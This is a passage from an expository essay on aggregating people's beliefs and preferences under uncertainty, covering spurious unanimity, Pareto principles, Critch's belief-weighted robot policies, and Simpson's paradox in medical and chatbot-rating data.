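One way out is to let the planner value the same outcome differently depending on which state occurs. The planner can then add up Ann's and Bob's own expected utilities and fully respect the Pareto principle. But this gives Ann's utility a weight of 0.9 and Bob's a weight of 0.1 if s occurs, and reverses the weights if it doesn't. Ann's welfare would count nine times as much as Bob's in one state merely because she had expected that state, and it is hard to see why a correct forecast should justify this.

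### Whether the agreement deserves respect

Mongin calls agreements like Ann and Bob's spurious unanimity, because they share a preference but not the reasons for it. He argues that a planner needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that people's preference for an option isn't enough, since they may, for example, have formed it without considering the option's wider effects. A planner who relies only on individuals must therefore adopt their reasons. Ann accepts the gamble because she thinks s is likely and she gains if s happens, while Bob accepts it because he thinks s is unlikely and he loses if s happens. The planner can't accept both sets of reasons, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between them. Mongin concludes that the planner may ignore the agreement, but not that the gamble is a bad idea.

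He illustrates this with a bridge between two countries. The people of the poorer one all want it. Some expect it to bring in many foreign goods and techniques, which they hope will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge.

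Mongin shows that, under Savage's axioms, two people must agree for opposite reasons about infinitely many choices if they assign different probabilities to some event and rank some pair of consequences in opposite orders. One of them will think some event more likely than not, while the other thinks it less likely than not. A gamble can then give each person the consequence they prefer in the case they think more likely, and both will prefer it to the gamble with the consequences swapped.

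Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the best-known example in 2004. Two gentlemen both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. The Ann and Bob table describes such a duel if s means that Ann wins. Ann and Bob also agree on a reason not to fight, because both expect the duel to leave the pair worse off in total. Ann expects 0.70 for herself and −0.90 for Bob, which adds up to −0.20. Bob makes the same calculation about her, so each thinks the other is making a mistake.

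One serious objection to weakening the full Pareto principle is that how much someone values an outcome may depend on which state of the world occurs. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, report that Sprumont and Darrell Duffie reject attempts to weaken the principle partly for this reason. If values do depend on the state, a person's choices don't reveal their beliefs separately from their utilities.

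Suppose Ann and Bob are farmers and s is a dry summer. Dry weather ruins Ann's crops and wet weather ruins Bob's. Both may think dry and wet summers are equally likely, but need a payment much more when their own crops fail. If we change Ann's probability of s from 0.9 to 0.5 and multiply her utilities by 1.8 in dry summers and 0.2 in wet ones, she makes the same choices as before. The contract is then worth 1.62 to her in a dry summer and −0.22 in a wet one, and the reverse to Bob. Each still expects 0.70, but now the averaged utility is also 0.70 in both states and the covariance is zero. In this case the contract is mutual insurance, and a planner who refused it would harm both farmers.

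So the same choices are compatible with a covariance of 0.80 and a covariance of zero. Mongin sets such cases aside, and Brandl treats them as a limit on his own method. He considers it reasonable to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state when an investor cares only about an asset's final value, but not when the state also affects the person's health. To learn which covariance is correct, a planner has to ask Ann and Bob what they think will happen, or find out why they want the contract, because watching them choose isn't enough.

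Mongin extends his criticism to choices without uncertainty, where it is less convincing. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want only the first effect, the sentimentalists want only the second, and each group accepts the effect it dislikes to get the one it wants. Mongin thinks the planner shouldn't endorse this agreement either, but political compromises often work this way. If each group values the effect it wants at 3 and the other at −1, both gain 2, and the bridge also comes out ahead on the averaged values. Both groups can get what they expect, whereas Ann and Bob can't both win the duel. Ann and Bob's agreement is suspect because it rests on beliefs that can't both be accurate, not because their reasons differ.

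Whether the covariance is part of the decision content therefore depends on the group's aim. The planner needs it if the aim is to let people take the risks they judge worthwhile. But if the aim is for people to fare well, a covariance that comes only from conflicting forecasts reflects expected benefits that can't all occur.

### When a majority's reasons contradict its verdict

A similar conflict arises when people give yes-or-no answers. Three council members are voting on a bridge. Each will support it only if they believe both that it will bring trade and that more trade would be good for the town.

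| | Will it bring trade? | Would more trade be good? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for building and a majority rejects the bridge. The council builds if it votes on the reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly.

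The covariance identity also applies here if we count yes as 1 and no as 0. Two thirds of the members say yes to each question, so the product of the averages is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Only one third say yes to both, so the covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9. We can't tell from the votes on each reason how many members support the bridge. If two members said yes to both questions and one said no to both, each reason would still pass by two to one, but the bridge would also have a majority.

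The right way of voting depends on the purpose. A court that must publish a reasoned judgment has cause to vote on the reasons, since it could not otherwise explain its ruling from its own findings. A council that needs its members' support to carry out the project has cause to vote on the conclusion, because voting on the reasons would commit it to a bridge that two of its three members still oppose.

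### Requiring people to agree on the probabilities

Most attempts to repair group decisions under uncertainty keep the planner rational and narrow the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler limited it to options for which everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. Their version doesn't apply to the duel, where Ann thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of winning and Bob thinks she has a 10 per cent chance. It also blocks the argument about private prizes, because Ann and Bob disagree about how likely a bet on s is to pay out.

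They proved that a planner who follows this restricted principle must use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. The planner therefore averages beliefs and utilities separately and discards the covariance between them. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the planner must still choose the weights.

Brandl shows how further conditions can fix them. The most distinctive one concerns a person who was indifferent to everything and then acquires preferences. If the group was previously indifferent between two options, it must now side with this person, provided the person's probabilities for the outcomes of both options match the group's. Another condition prevents the ranking of a sufficiently rich set of options from changing because of preferences about redundant ones, meaning options that everyone finds exactly as good as something already in the set. The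 remaining four are milder:

- If everyone is indifferent to everything, so is the group.
- Nobody can impose their beliefs on the group.
- Small changes in people's preferences have small effects.
- It doesn't matter who holds which preferences.

Only one rule meets all six conditions when there are at least three people and four outcomes, leaving aside cases where everyone's tastes are identical or exactly opposed. The rule averages everyone's beliefs with equal weight, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds the rescaled utilities. Brandl calls this belief-averaging and relative utilitarianism.

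If victory, defeat and no duel are the only outcomes, the formula gives each person 1 for victory, 0 for defeat and 0.55 for no duel. Fighting gives a total of 1 whoever wins, and not fighting gives 1.10, so the planner calls the duel off. But the rescaling rests on the same moral assumption as it did for the three friends, and Brandl acknowledges that it makes sense only if the outcomes include the best and worst possible for each person. If the decision could ruin Ann but would barely affect Bob, somebody would have to argue for different weights, which Brandl describes as a serious ethical challenge.

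Separate averaging can also fail when people agree about the relevant probabilities. In a talk on their work, Pivato and Tchouante describe two people who start with the same beliefs about three states, with r and t at 49 per cent each and s at 2 per cent. Option α gives each person 100 in r or t, and option β gives each person 100 in s. One person then privately learns that t is false, and the other that r is false.

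| | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who has ruled out t | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Person who has ruled out r | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The two people have the same tastes, and both give α a 96 per cent chance of paying out. They expect it to be worth 96 and prefer it, so the restricted Pareto principle requires the planner to choose α, as does the averaged belief. But r and t are both false, so the true state is s and α pays nothing. The two people's agreement about the chance of a payment comes from different gaps in their knowledge.

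Mongin gives a similar example in which two people draw balls from an urn without showing each other the results. He adds that the problem disappears once they tell each other what they think, because each can then work out what the other has seen. Brandl makes the same point about private information, but notes that not all disagreement comes from it. The two duellists may know each other's opinions and still both expect to win. A geometric average of the probabilities would correctly identify s here, and it also works better than an ordinary average when new evidence arrives.

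Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to events on which people with very different opinions would almost agree. A plausible example is whether the last digit of a very precise temperature reading will be even, which optimists and pessimists about the weather would both put at about 50 per cent. This restricted principle implies that the planner must use a weighted sum of utilities, but it implies nothing about the planner's forecasts. They prefer not to derive the group's beliefs from a Pareto principle because they argue that what is likely to happen is a factual question and whose welfare counts is an ethical one, so there is no reason to settle both with the same theorem. This seems right, though it leaves a planner facing Ann and Bob without a method for estimating the chance of s.

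### Allowing trade but not betting

The restricted principle is sometimes too narrow, since it doesn't apply to any agreement between people who forecast the outcomes differently, even if a trade would plainly help them both. In 2014 Gilboa and Schmeidler, with Larry Samuelson, proposed no-betting Pareto. Under this principle, the planner follows a unanimous preference if there is also a single belief that would lead everyone to that preference if they all held it.

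The duel fails this test. If Ann and Bob both gave s a probability of p, she would expect 2p − 1.1 and he would expect 0.9 − 2p. Ann would fight only if p were above 0.55 and Bob only if it were below 0.45, so they would never both fight if they shared the same p. The farmers' contract passes because both farmers gain from it if they think dry and wet summers are equally likely.

No-betting Pareto therefore distinguishes insurance from a bet well, but it doesn't remove the impossibility. In the argument about private prizes, Ann prefers the bet on s and Bob is indifferent. Their preferences would not change if both held Ann's belief, so the principle still applies and the planner must still adopt her 90 per cent. By the same reasoning, Bob's prize requires the planner to adopt 10 per cent. The principle works as a test of particular trades, but a planner who wants to rank every option by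 expected utility and give everyone some weight needs a narrower principle.

### People who are unsure of the probabilities

Ann may not have an exact probability for s. In a model by Truman Bewley, each person has a range of plausible probabilities and judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in that range. Otherwise the person may reserve judgment.

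This vagueness sometimes helps. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a 2016 theorem by Eric Danan and colleagues, under which a planner with beliefs of this kind can respect the ordinary Pareto principle and give everyone some weight, as long as at least one probability is plausible to everybody. In the duel, for example, Ann is sure she wants to fight only if her whole range lies above 0.55, and Bob only if his whole range lies below 0.45. If their ranges overlap, they can't both be sure, so the spurious agreement doesn't arise.

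But the escape depends on treating every probability in the range as equally plausible. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets plausibility vary by degree. Each person gives every probability a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible ones and rises as plausibility falls. An option is at least as good as another if, for every probability, its expected utility plus the penalty is at least as high as the other's expected utility. Less plausible probabilities therefore have less influence on the comparison.

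Nakamura assumes that for each person there is some pair of outcomes that matters only to that person. He proves that the planner's penalty for each probability must be at least as large as every individual's penalty multiplied by that individual's weight. The planner must also give at least one probability a penalty of zero, so everyone with a positive weight must give that probability a penalty of zero too. If Ann finds 0.50 the single most plausible probability and Bob finds 0.51 the single most plausible, the planner therefore has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as their own.

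Kurata and Nakamura find that even identical probability ranges can cause problems if the planner must also respect people's reserved judgments, so that when nobody judges one option at least as good as another, the planner doesn't either. Suppose two politicians both think the probability of some event lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform gives the first a utility of 30 if the event occurs and −70 if it doesn't, and gives the second the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. The first politician expects 10 from the reform at a probability of 0.8, and the second expects 10 at a different point in their shared range, 0.2. Neither therefore judges the status quo at least as good as the reform, so the planner can't either, even though the reform's average utility is −20 whether or not the event occurs.

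If people's tastes are diverse enough, the new principle lets the planner give weight either only to people who share one exact probability or only to a single person's tastes. This restriction seems to come from the combination of conflicting tastes and uncertain forecasts, because the same principle has no such effect when people agree on the probabilities and are unsure only of their own tastes. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, show that in that case the planner must keep some weighted sum for every combination of utility functions that the individuals consider possible, which extends Harsanyi's theorem rather than proving an impossibility.

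One remedy is to apply Pareto principles only when people's tastes over the relevant outcomes don't conflict. Danan and colleagues call their version common-taste Pareto. It allows people to disagree about probabilities but not about which outcomes are better, which is the opposite of the restricted principle of 2004. It therefore doesn't apply to the duel. Under this principle, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and every probability the planner considers must be a weighted average of probabilities that the individuals find plausible.

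This still allows the planner to be more confident than anyone has reason to be. Suppose both politicians get 30 from the reform if the event occurs and −70 if it doesn't, so they need a probability of at least 0.7 to favour it. One thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3. Common-taste Pareto permits a planner to settle on 0.8 alone and adopt the reform, although neither politician is convinced that it is at least as good as the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) close this gap by extending the principle to reserved judgments. For every combination of the individuals' plausible probabilities, the planner must keep at least one weighted average. For 0.6 and 0.3, the planner must therefore consider some probability between them, at which the reform does worse than the status quo.

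## Acting for two people with different beliefs once evidence arrives

An agent that acts only after learning whether s occurred doesn't need to forecast s. Ann and Bob's disagreement about s still matters if they choose the agent's instructions beforehand, because their forecasts affect which instructions they want. The plan that suits them both can require the agent to favour whoever turns out to be right.

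### Dividing a cake of unknown colour

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example that fits Ann and Bob. They jointly own a robot that will look at a cake and then divide it. Let s be the event that the cake is red rather than green. Ann gives s a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. Neither cares about the colour, and each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Each starts with a weight of 0.5.

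A plan tells the robot what to do with a red cake and what to do with a green one. If A and B stand for Ann's and Bob's utilities, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is

0.5 × [0.9 × A(red) + 0.1 × A(green)] + 0.5 × [0.1 × B(red) + 0.9 × B(green)].

Grouping the terms by colour gives

[0.45 × A(red) + 0.05 × B(red)] + [0.05 × A(green) + 0.45 × B(green)].

What the robot does with a red cake affects only the first bracket, so it can maximise the two brackets separately. Once it sees red, the weights move from 50:50 to 90:10, and Ann's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's. This is because each person's new weight is proportional to their initial weight times the probability they gave to what the robot saw.

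| Weighted sum | All to Ann | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cake | 13.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Green cake | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

Ann therefore gets the whole cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Before the cake appears, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot that instead goes back to equal weights after seeing the cake will halve it whatever the colour, because halving scores 20 and giving everything to one person scores 15. Each person gets 20, and both would have rejected this robot in advance.

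*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that no other fixed weights solve the problem. If Ann's share of the weight is below one third, Bob always gets the whole cake, and if it is above two thirds, Ann does. In between, the robot always halves it. At exactly one third, halving ties with giving everything to Bob, but even a robot that used the colour to break the tie could give Ann no more than 20. At exactly two thirds, the same is true with Ann and Bob swapped.

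Milder disagreements may not lead to a bet. If Ann gave s a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4, the weights would move only to 60:40 and the robot would still halve the cake. Both would prefer this to the bet, from which each would expect only 18.

### Critch's theorem

Critch extends this to a machine that makes a finite series of observations and choices. A policy tells the machine what to do after every possible history. It is Pareto-optimal, in his formal definition, if no other policy gives both people a higher expected utility, each judged by their own beliefs. He proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are some initial weights, none of them negative, for which every choice maximises the sum over people of

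initial weight × probability the person gave to the observations so far × the person's own expected utility.

The proof begins with every pair of expected utilities, one for each person, that some policy can achieve. The machine can pick between policies at random before it starts, so these pairs form a convex polygon. Each Pareto-optimal point on its edge therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities.

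Critch then imagines a weighted coin toss that decides whose beliefs the world follows, Ann's or Bob's, and makes the same person's utility function the correct one. The weighted sum is the machine's expected utility in this imaginary world. As observations arrive, the machine updates its probabilities for the coin by Bayes' rule, and those probabilities are the shifting weights. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction. It ties the question of whose beliefs are accurate to the question of whose values are correct, although Ann and Bob may keep the two entirely separate.

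If both people have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

The theorem assumes that the machine remembers everything, and that both people know its policy and each other's beliefs and still disagree. This last condition is hard to meet, because if Bob has seen something Ann hasn't, she should want to learn it before settling on a policy. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange. The theorem also doesn't determine the initial weights. A machine that ignores Bob completely is Pareto-optimal, so Ann and Bob still have to bargain.

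Small differences in accuracy compound because the probabilities multiply. If Ann gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.5, weights that started equal become about 86:14 in Ann's favor.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple version of such a machine. It moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wants it to reach the first of two goals and believes that every move works. The other wants it to reach the second goal and believes that a move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always worked, the machine set off towards the second goal, then turned towards the first after eight successful moves. Each success had cut the ratio of the second owner's weight to the first's by a fifth, so after eight the ratio was 17 per cent of its original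 value.

In a slippery world, the machine's first move failed. The first owner had given this failure zero probability, so that owner's weight fell to zero and no later observation could restore it. Anyone who shares such a machine therefore takes a large risk by being absolutely certain.

Desai and colleagues also simulated how the losing owner would rate the machine along the way. The owner who believed in slippery ice expected a good result until the machine turned, then their estimate dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues note that losing owners may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell make a similar point about contracts that settle bets between two sides. Such contracts could attract both sides, provided that both still honour them once one side has lost.

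### The case for returning to equal weights

When the red cake appears, the bet leaves Bob with none. Giving it all to Ann and halving it are both Pareto-optimal among the options that remain, since Ann does better under the first and Bob under the second. The Pareto principle therefore supports the bet only before the cake appears.

Bob can object that a mistaken forecast doesn't make his hunger matter less. He can add that the bet gives the pair a total of 30 whatever the colour, while halving gives them 40. Mongin calls agreement like Ann and Bob's "spurious unanimity".

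The penalty for a wrong prediction also carries over to later decisions. Suppose a second cake arrives, with nothing to predict about it, and utilities from the two cakes add up. The weights are still 90:10, so whoever won the first cake also gets the second. In advance, each person expects 54 from this arrangement, compared with 47 from betting on the first cake and halving the second, so they both accept it. But Bob's mistake about the first cake then reduces his influence over an unrelated decision.

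A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality in such cases, because in practice they often seem to prefer a fairer result. A commenter on the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* offered another reason to refuse the bet. An AI may have better probabilities than anyone it serves, and could do what everyone would want if they knew those probabilities. If Ann and Bob knew them, they wouldn't both want the bet, because it appeals to both of them only while their forecasts differ, as the duel does.

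Giving Ann's forecasts more weight is easier to justify than giving her more cake. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, describes two experts on a disease. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of no outbreak and a 10 per cent chance of a mild one, while the second is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. The first is now certain that it is mild and the second that it is severe, so averaging their updated forecasts gives 50 per cent each. Averaging the original forecasts and then updating gives 9 per cent for mild and 91 per cent for severe, because the first expert had thought any outbreak unlikely, which the updated forecasts alone don't show.

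Yang argues that the two procedures should be required to agree only if the experts gave the same probability to each possibility that the news ruled out, since the news is then no evidence of who is more credible. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) gives a similar condition for ordinary averaging, which produces the same result in either order when a group learns the truth about something everyone had given the same probability.

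Moving all the weight to the better predictor can make even forecasts worse. Suppose half of all cakes are red, and Ann always puts the chance of red at 60 per cent while Bob always puts it at 35. Their average of 47.5 per cent is closer to the truth than either forecast, but after enough cakes Ann will have nearly all the weight. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this effect in standard models of markets, where selecting the most accurate trader means that opposite biases no longer offset each other.

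Shifting weights may also give people a reason to lie. Suppose Ann honestly reports 0.9 and Bob, who still believes 0.1, reports 0.5. The robot will now halve a red cake, because that scores 14 and giving it all to Ann scores 13.5, and it will still give Bob all of a green one. Bob expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 by his real beliefs, instead of 27, while Ann expects only 18. One of the referees thought shifting weights would encourage honesty, because a person gains by supplying a model that predicts well, but Critch lists the lack of protection against false reports as a limitation of his method.

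Giving more weight to the owner whose beliefs better predicted the evidence seems most defensible when both owners understand this bet, accept it freely and limit what it can affect. People who never negotiated haven't consented to lose influence by being wrong, so equal weights are easier to justify for an agent that serves them.

### What a single combined record can do

Suppose the robot's makers store only the table of weighted sums and delete Ann's and Bob's separate probabilities and utilities. The robot can still carry out the initial plan by looking up the colour and picking the highest number in that row.

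The robot can use the table even when the evidence is indirect, if Ann and Bob agree on how reliable it is. Suppose the cake is in a box and a baker says it is red. Ann and Bob both think the baker names the right colour 80 per cent of the time. The robot multiplies the red row by 0.8 and the green row by 0.2 and adds the results. Ann's option scores 11.1, halving scores 10 and Bob's option scores 3.9, so Ann gets the cake. Both people's beliefs would have led to the same calculation.

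But the table isn't enough to correct a factual error. Suppose Ann misread the label on the box and should have given red a probability of 0.5. With separate records, the makers could recalculate. A green cake would have weights of 0.25 for Ann and 0.45 for Bob. Halving it would score 14 and giving it all to Bob would score 13.5, so the robot should halve it.

Another pair could have produced the same table. Both people thought red and green equally likely from the start. But this Ann gets 1.8 times as much utility from red cake as the original Ann and 0.2 times as much from green, while Bob's tastes are the reverse. This Ann made no mistake, so a green cake should still go to Bob. No calculation from the table alone can therefore give the right answer for both pairs.

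Changing the weights runs into a similar problem. Suppose Ann and Bob give Bob five sixths of the initial weight because he paid five sixths of the robot's price. For the original pair, the robot should now halve a red cake, which scores 4.67 against 4.5 for giving it all to Ann. But the table would also fit two people who both think the colours equally likely and both want Ann to have red cakes and Bob green ones. Each gets 27 if Ann has all of a red cake, 20 if they halve it and 3 if Bob has it all, and the reverse for a green cake. Changing their weights makes no difference because they agree about everything, so the robot should still give all of a red cake to Ann.

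Storing one table for each person would solve the problem with weights but not the problem with errors, because each entry would still be a probability multiplied by a utility.

If the cake turns out to be blue, the combined table has no row for it. If both people gave blue a probability of zero, Critch's theorem doesn't help either, because every option scores zero and the theorem allows any choice. Separate records would at least show that neither person cares about colour, so the makers could start again with equal weights and halve the cake.

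### Why choices don't separate belief from utility

Correcting Ann's forecast would be difficult even if the robot served only her. As with the two farmers, her choices don't reveal her beliefs separately from her utilities if those utilities may depend on the state. Savage's axioms yield a single set of probabilities only by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

The robot's choices are ambiguous in the same way. Its red row of 13.5, 10 and 1.5 could be a probability of 0.5 times utilities of 27, 20 and 3, or a probability of 0.9 times utilities of 15, 11.1 and 1.7. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory* examines what happens to his impossibility result if utility may depend on the state. Critch's robot satisfies both owners by letting utility depend on the state, but its choices then don't determine what the pair as a group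 believes about the cake.

To separate a person's beliefs from their tastes, someone has to ask about imaginary cases. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have under hypothetical probabilities. Suppose Ann would swap nine raffle tickets valid only if the cake is green for one valid only if it is red, with the same prize for each. The makers could ask what she would do if she thought the colours equally likely. If she would then swap one for one, her tastes don't depend on the colour and the nine-to-one rate comes from her beliefs. If she would still swap nine for one, the rate comes from her tastes.

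*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities. It adds that a different set of axioms, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises their result. It uses a second set of preferences, over lotteries that fix the chance of each combination of state and prize, such as a 30 per cent chance that the cake is red and Ann eats half of it. The makers would have to ask Ann and Bob about such lotteries separately, because the robot's combined table doesn't show how either of them would answer.

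## Pooled figures that reverse the result in every group: Simpson's paradox

Ann and Bob's combined table was hard to correct because it mixed beliefs with tastes. Even when every answer is clear and honest, pooling can mislead if a different mix of people judges each option. In Simpson's paradox, one option does better than another in every group but worse overall. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) recounts in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that Edward Simpson analysed the effect in 1951, about fifty years after Karl Pearson and Udny Yule reported something similar.

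### Two treatments for kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared several treatments for kidney stones, including open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery. Each of these two groups had 350 patients. A treatment counted as a success if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres. Keyhole surgery succeeded in 289 patients and open surgery in 273. But when the patients are divided by stone size, open surgery has the higher success rate in each group, as shown by the figures that Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) reproduce in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*.

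| | Small stones (under 2 cm) | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors mostly chose open surgery for them. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the keyhole patients.

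If keyhole surgery had kept its own success rate for each stone size but treated the same mix of patients as open surgery, it would have succeeded in 73.2 per cent of cases instead of 82.6. Its easier cases therefore raised its pooled rate by 9.4 percentage points. Open surgery succeeded in 78.0 per cent of cases with that mix, 4.8 points more than keyhole surgery would have. Subtracting 4.8 from 9.4 gives keyhole surgery's pooled lead of 4.6 points.

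None of the differences between the treatments is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence of which treatment works best. They also leave out cost, which Charig and colleagues estimated at £3,500 for open surgery and £1,861 for keyhole surgery.

### The same numbers as ratings of a chatbot

Suppose a developer is choosing between detailed and brief answers for a chatbot. Each rater compares a new answer, written in one of the two styles, with a baseline answer and picks the better one. Lenient raters usually pick the new answer, while strict raters do so less often. The developer collects 350 comparisons for each style, and the results happen to match the kidney data.

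| | Lenient raters | Strict raters | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers beat the baseline | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Brief answers beat the baseline | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A developer who looks only at the last column will choose brief answers, although detailed answers did better with both groups. The detailed answers did worse overall because strict raters judged most of them.

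A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled results still reverses the preference found in each group. With the baseline at 0, detailed answers score 1.27 and brief answers 1.56, so the model predicts that 57 per cent of raters would choose a brief answer over a detailed one. Separate models for the two groups predict that 67.5 per cent of lenient raters and 55 per cent of strict raters would choose the detailed answer.

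### When a reversal can occur

An option's pooled win rate is a weighted average of its win rates in each group:

pooled rate = Σ (group's share of the option's ratings × option's rate in that group).

If two options have the same group shares, the difference between their pooled rates is

Σ (group's share × difference between the options' rates in that group).

When one option is ahead in every group, every difference in this sum is positive, so that option is also ahead overall. A reversal can therefore happen only if the group shares differ between the options. Harsanyi's weighted sum cannot produce such a reversal, because each person's weight is the same for every option.

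For a reversal to occur, the grouping must make a large difference to the outcome, in addition to the shares being unequal. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* tests for this in the kidney data using Cornfield's inequality. Across both treatments, the success rate was 88 per cent for small stones and 72 per cent for large ones. This 16-point gap is much bigger than the 5-point gap between the treatments. If stone size had made only a 2-point difference, no imbalance in stone size between the treatments could have produced the reversal.

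A direct vote between two options can't reverse in this way. Each rater who compares a detailed answer with a brief one contributes to both options' results, so each group must make up the same share of both. If detailed answers win 67.5 per cent of the lenient votes and 55 per cent of the strict ones, their pooled share will lie between those figures, however many raters each group has. A separate problem is that the vote may still pick the option with lower average utility, as it did for the three friends on holiday.

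Comparing win rates is risky when each option earned its rate with a different mix of opponents, prompts or raters. Suppose model X wins 9 of 10 games against a weak opponent and 36 of 90 against a strong one. Model Y wins 72 of 90 against the weak opponent and 3 of 10 against the strong one. X has the better record against each opponent, but overall Y has won 75 games out of 100 and X only 45.

*Age of LLM* (2026), which ranks language models by having them play a strategy game against one another, warns that points per match aren't directly comparable when models have faced different opponents. It therefore also fits a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength and would rank X above Y here. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, proves that average win rates and Bradley–Terry scores give the same ranking if all models are compared on the same tasks.

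Bradley–Terry scores can correct for uneven opponents because the data record who played whom, but they can't correct for uneven raters or prompts, as the scores of 1.27 and 1.56 showed. When groups want different things, the fitted reward also depends on the mix of options compared.

### Why the split figures aren't always right

Pearl argues that whether to use the pooled or the split figures depends on what caused what, so we can't choose between them from the numbers alone. He gives an example of 80 patients, half of whom took a drug.

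| | Group 1 recovered | Group 2 recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| No drug | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Suppose group 1 is men and group 2 is women. Men recover more often than women, with or without the drug, and are more likely to take it. If nothing else differs between those who took it and those who didn't, the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points for both sexes, and the pooled figures are misleading. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick pointed out that it would be absurd to rely on both sets of figures, because a doctor would then refuse the drug to any patient known to be a man or known to be a woman, but prescribe it to a patient whose sex was unknown.

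Now suppose that a coin toss decided who took the drug, and that patients are grouped by whether their blood pressure was low or high afterwards. Pearl uses blood pressure as a case where the pooled figures are right. Blood pressure was low in 30 of the 40 patients who took the drug and 10 of the 40 who didn't, and patients with low blood pressure recover more often. The drug also has a side effect that lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure measures only this side effect, because it leaves out the drug's main benefit of lowering blood pressure. Overall, the drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 50 per cent, so patients should take it.

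Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem explains the difference. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. A drug meets this condition when patients are grouped by sex, but it may not when they are grouped by blood pressure, because it can change how many have low blood pressure.

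His rule for choosing, the back-door criterion, is to split the data by a variable if the treatment doesn't affect it and splitting removes every misleading association between treatment and outcome. A variable that came before the treatment can still fail the second condition. Suppose two hidden factors both influence the variable, and one also influences who gets treated while the other influences who recovers. Even if the factors are unrelated in the population as a whole, they become related among people with the same value of the variable, so splitting creates an association between treatment and recovery that the treatment didn't cause.

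Splitting the data further can reverse the result again. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once the researchers also account for parents' income. The researchers can't tell when to stop splitting the data without knowing the causes.

Pearl considers the paradox resolved, though on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2016), he discussed four papers that didn't fully agree. The arithmetic can reverse even when nobody is asking about causes, which could be raised as an objection. The pooled figures also answer some questions correctly, such as how likely a patient known to have taken the drug is to have recovered. But someone choosing a treatment, or a style of answer, wants to know what would happen if everyone received it, which is a question about causes.

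The developer has to make the same distinction when grouping raters. It is reasonable to split them by how strict they were before the test, but splitting them by their mood afterwards could be a mistake, because a good answer may have improved their mood.

### Reweighting by group

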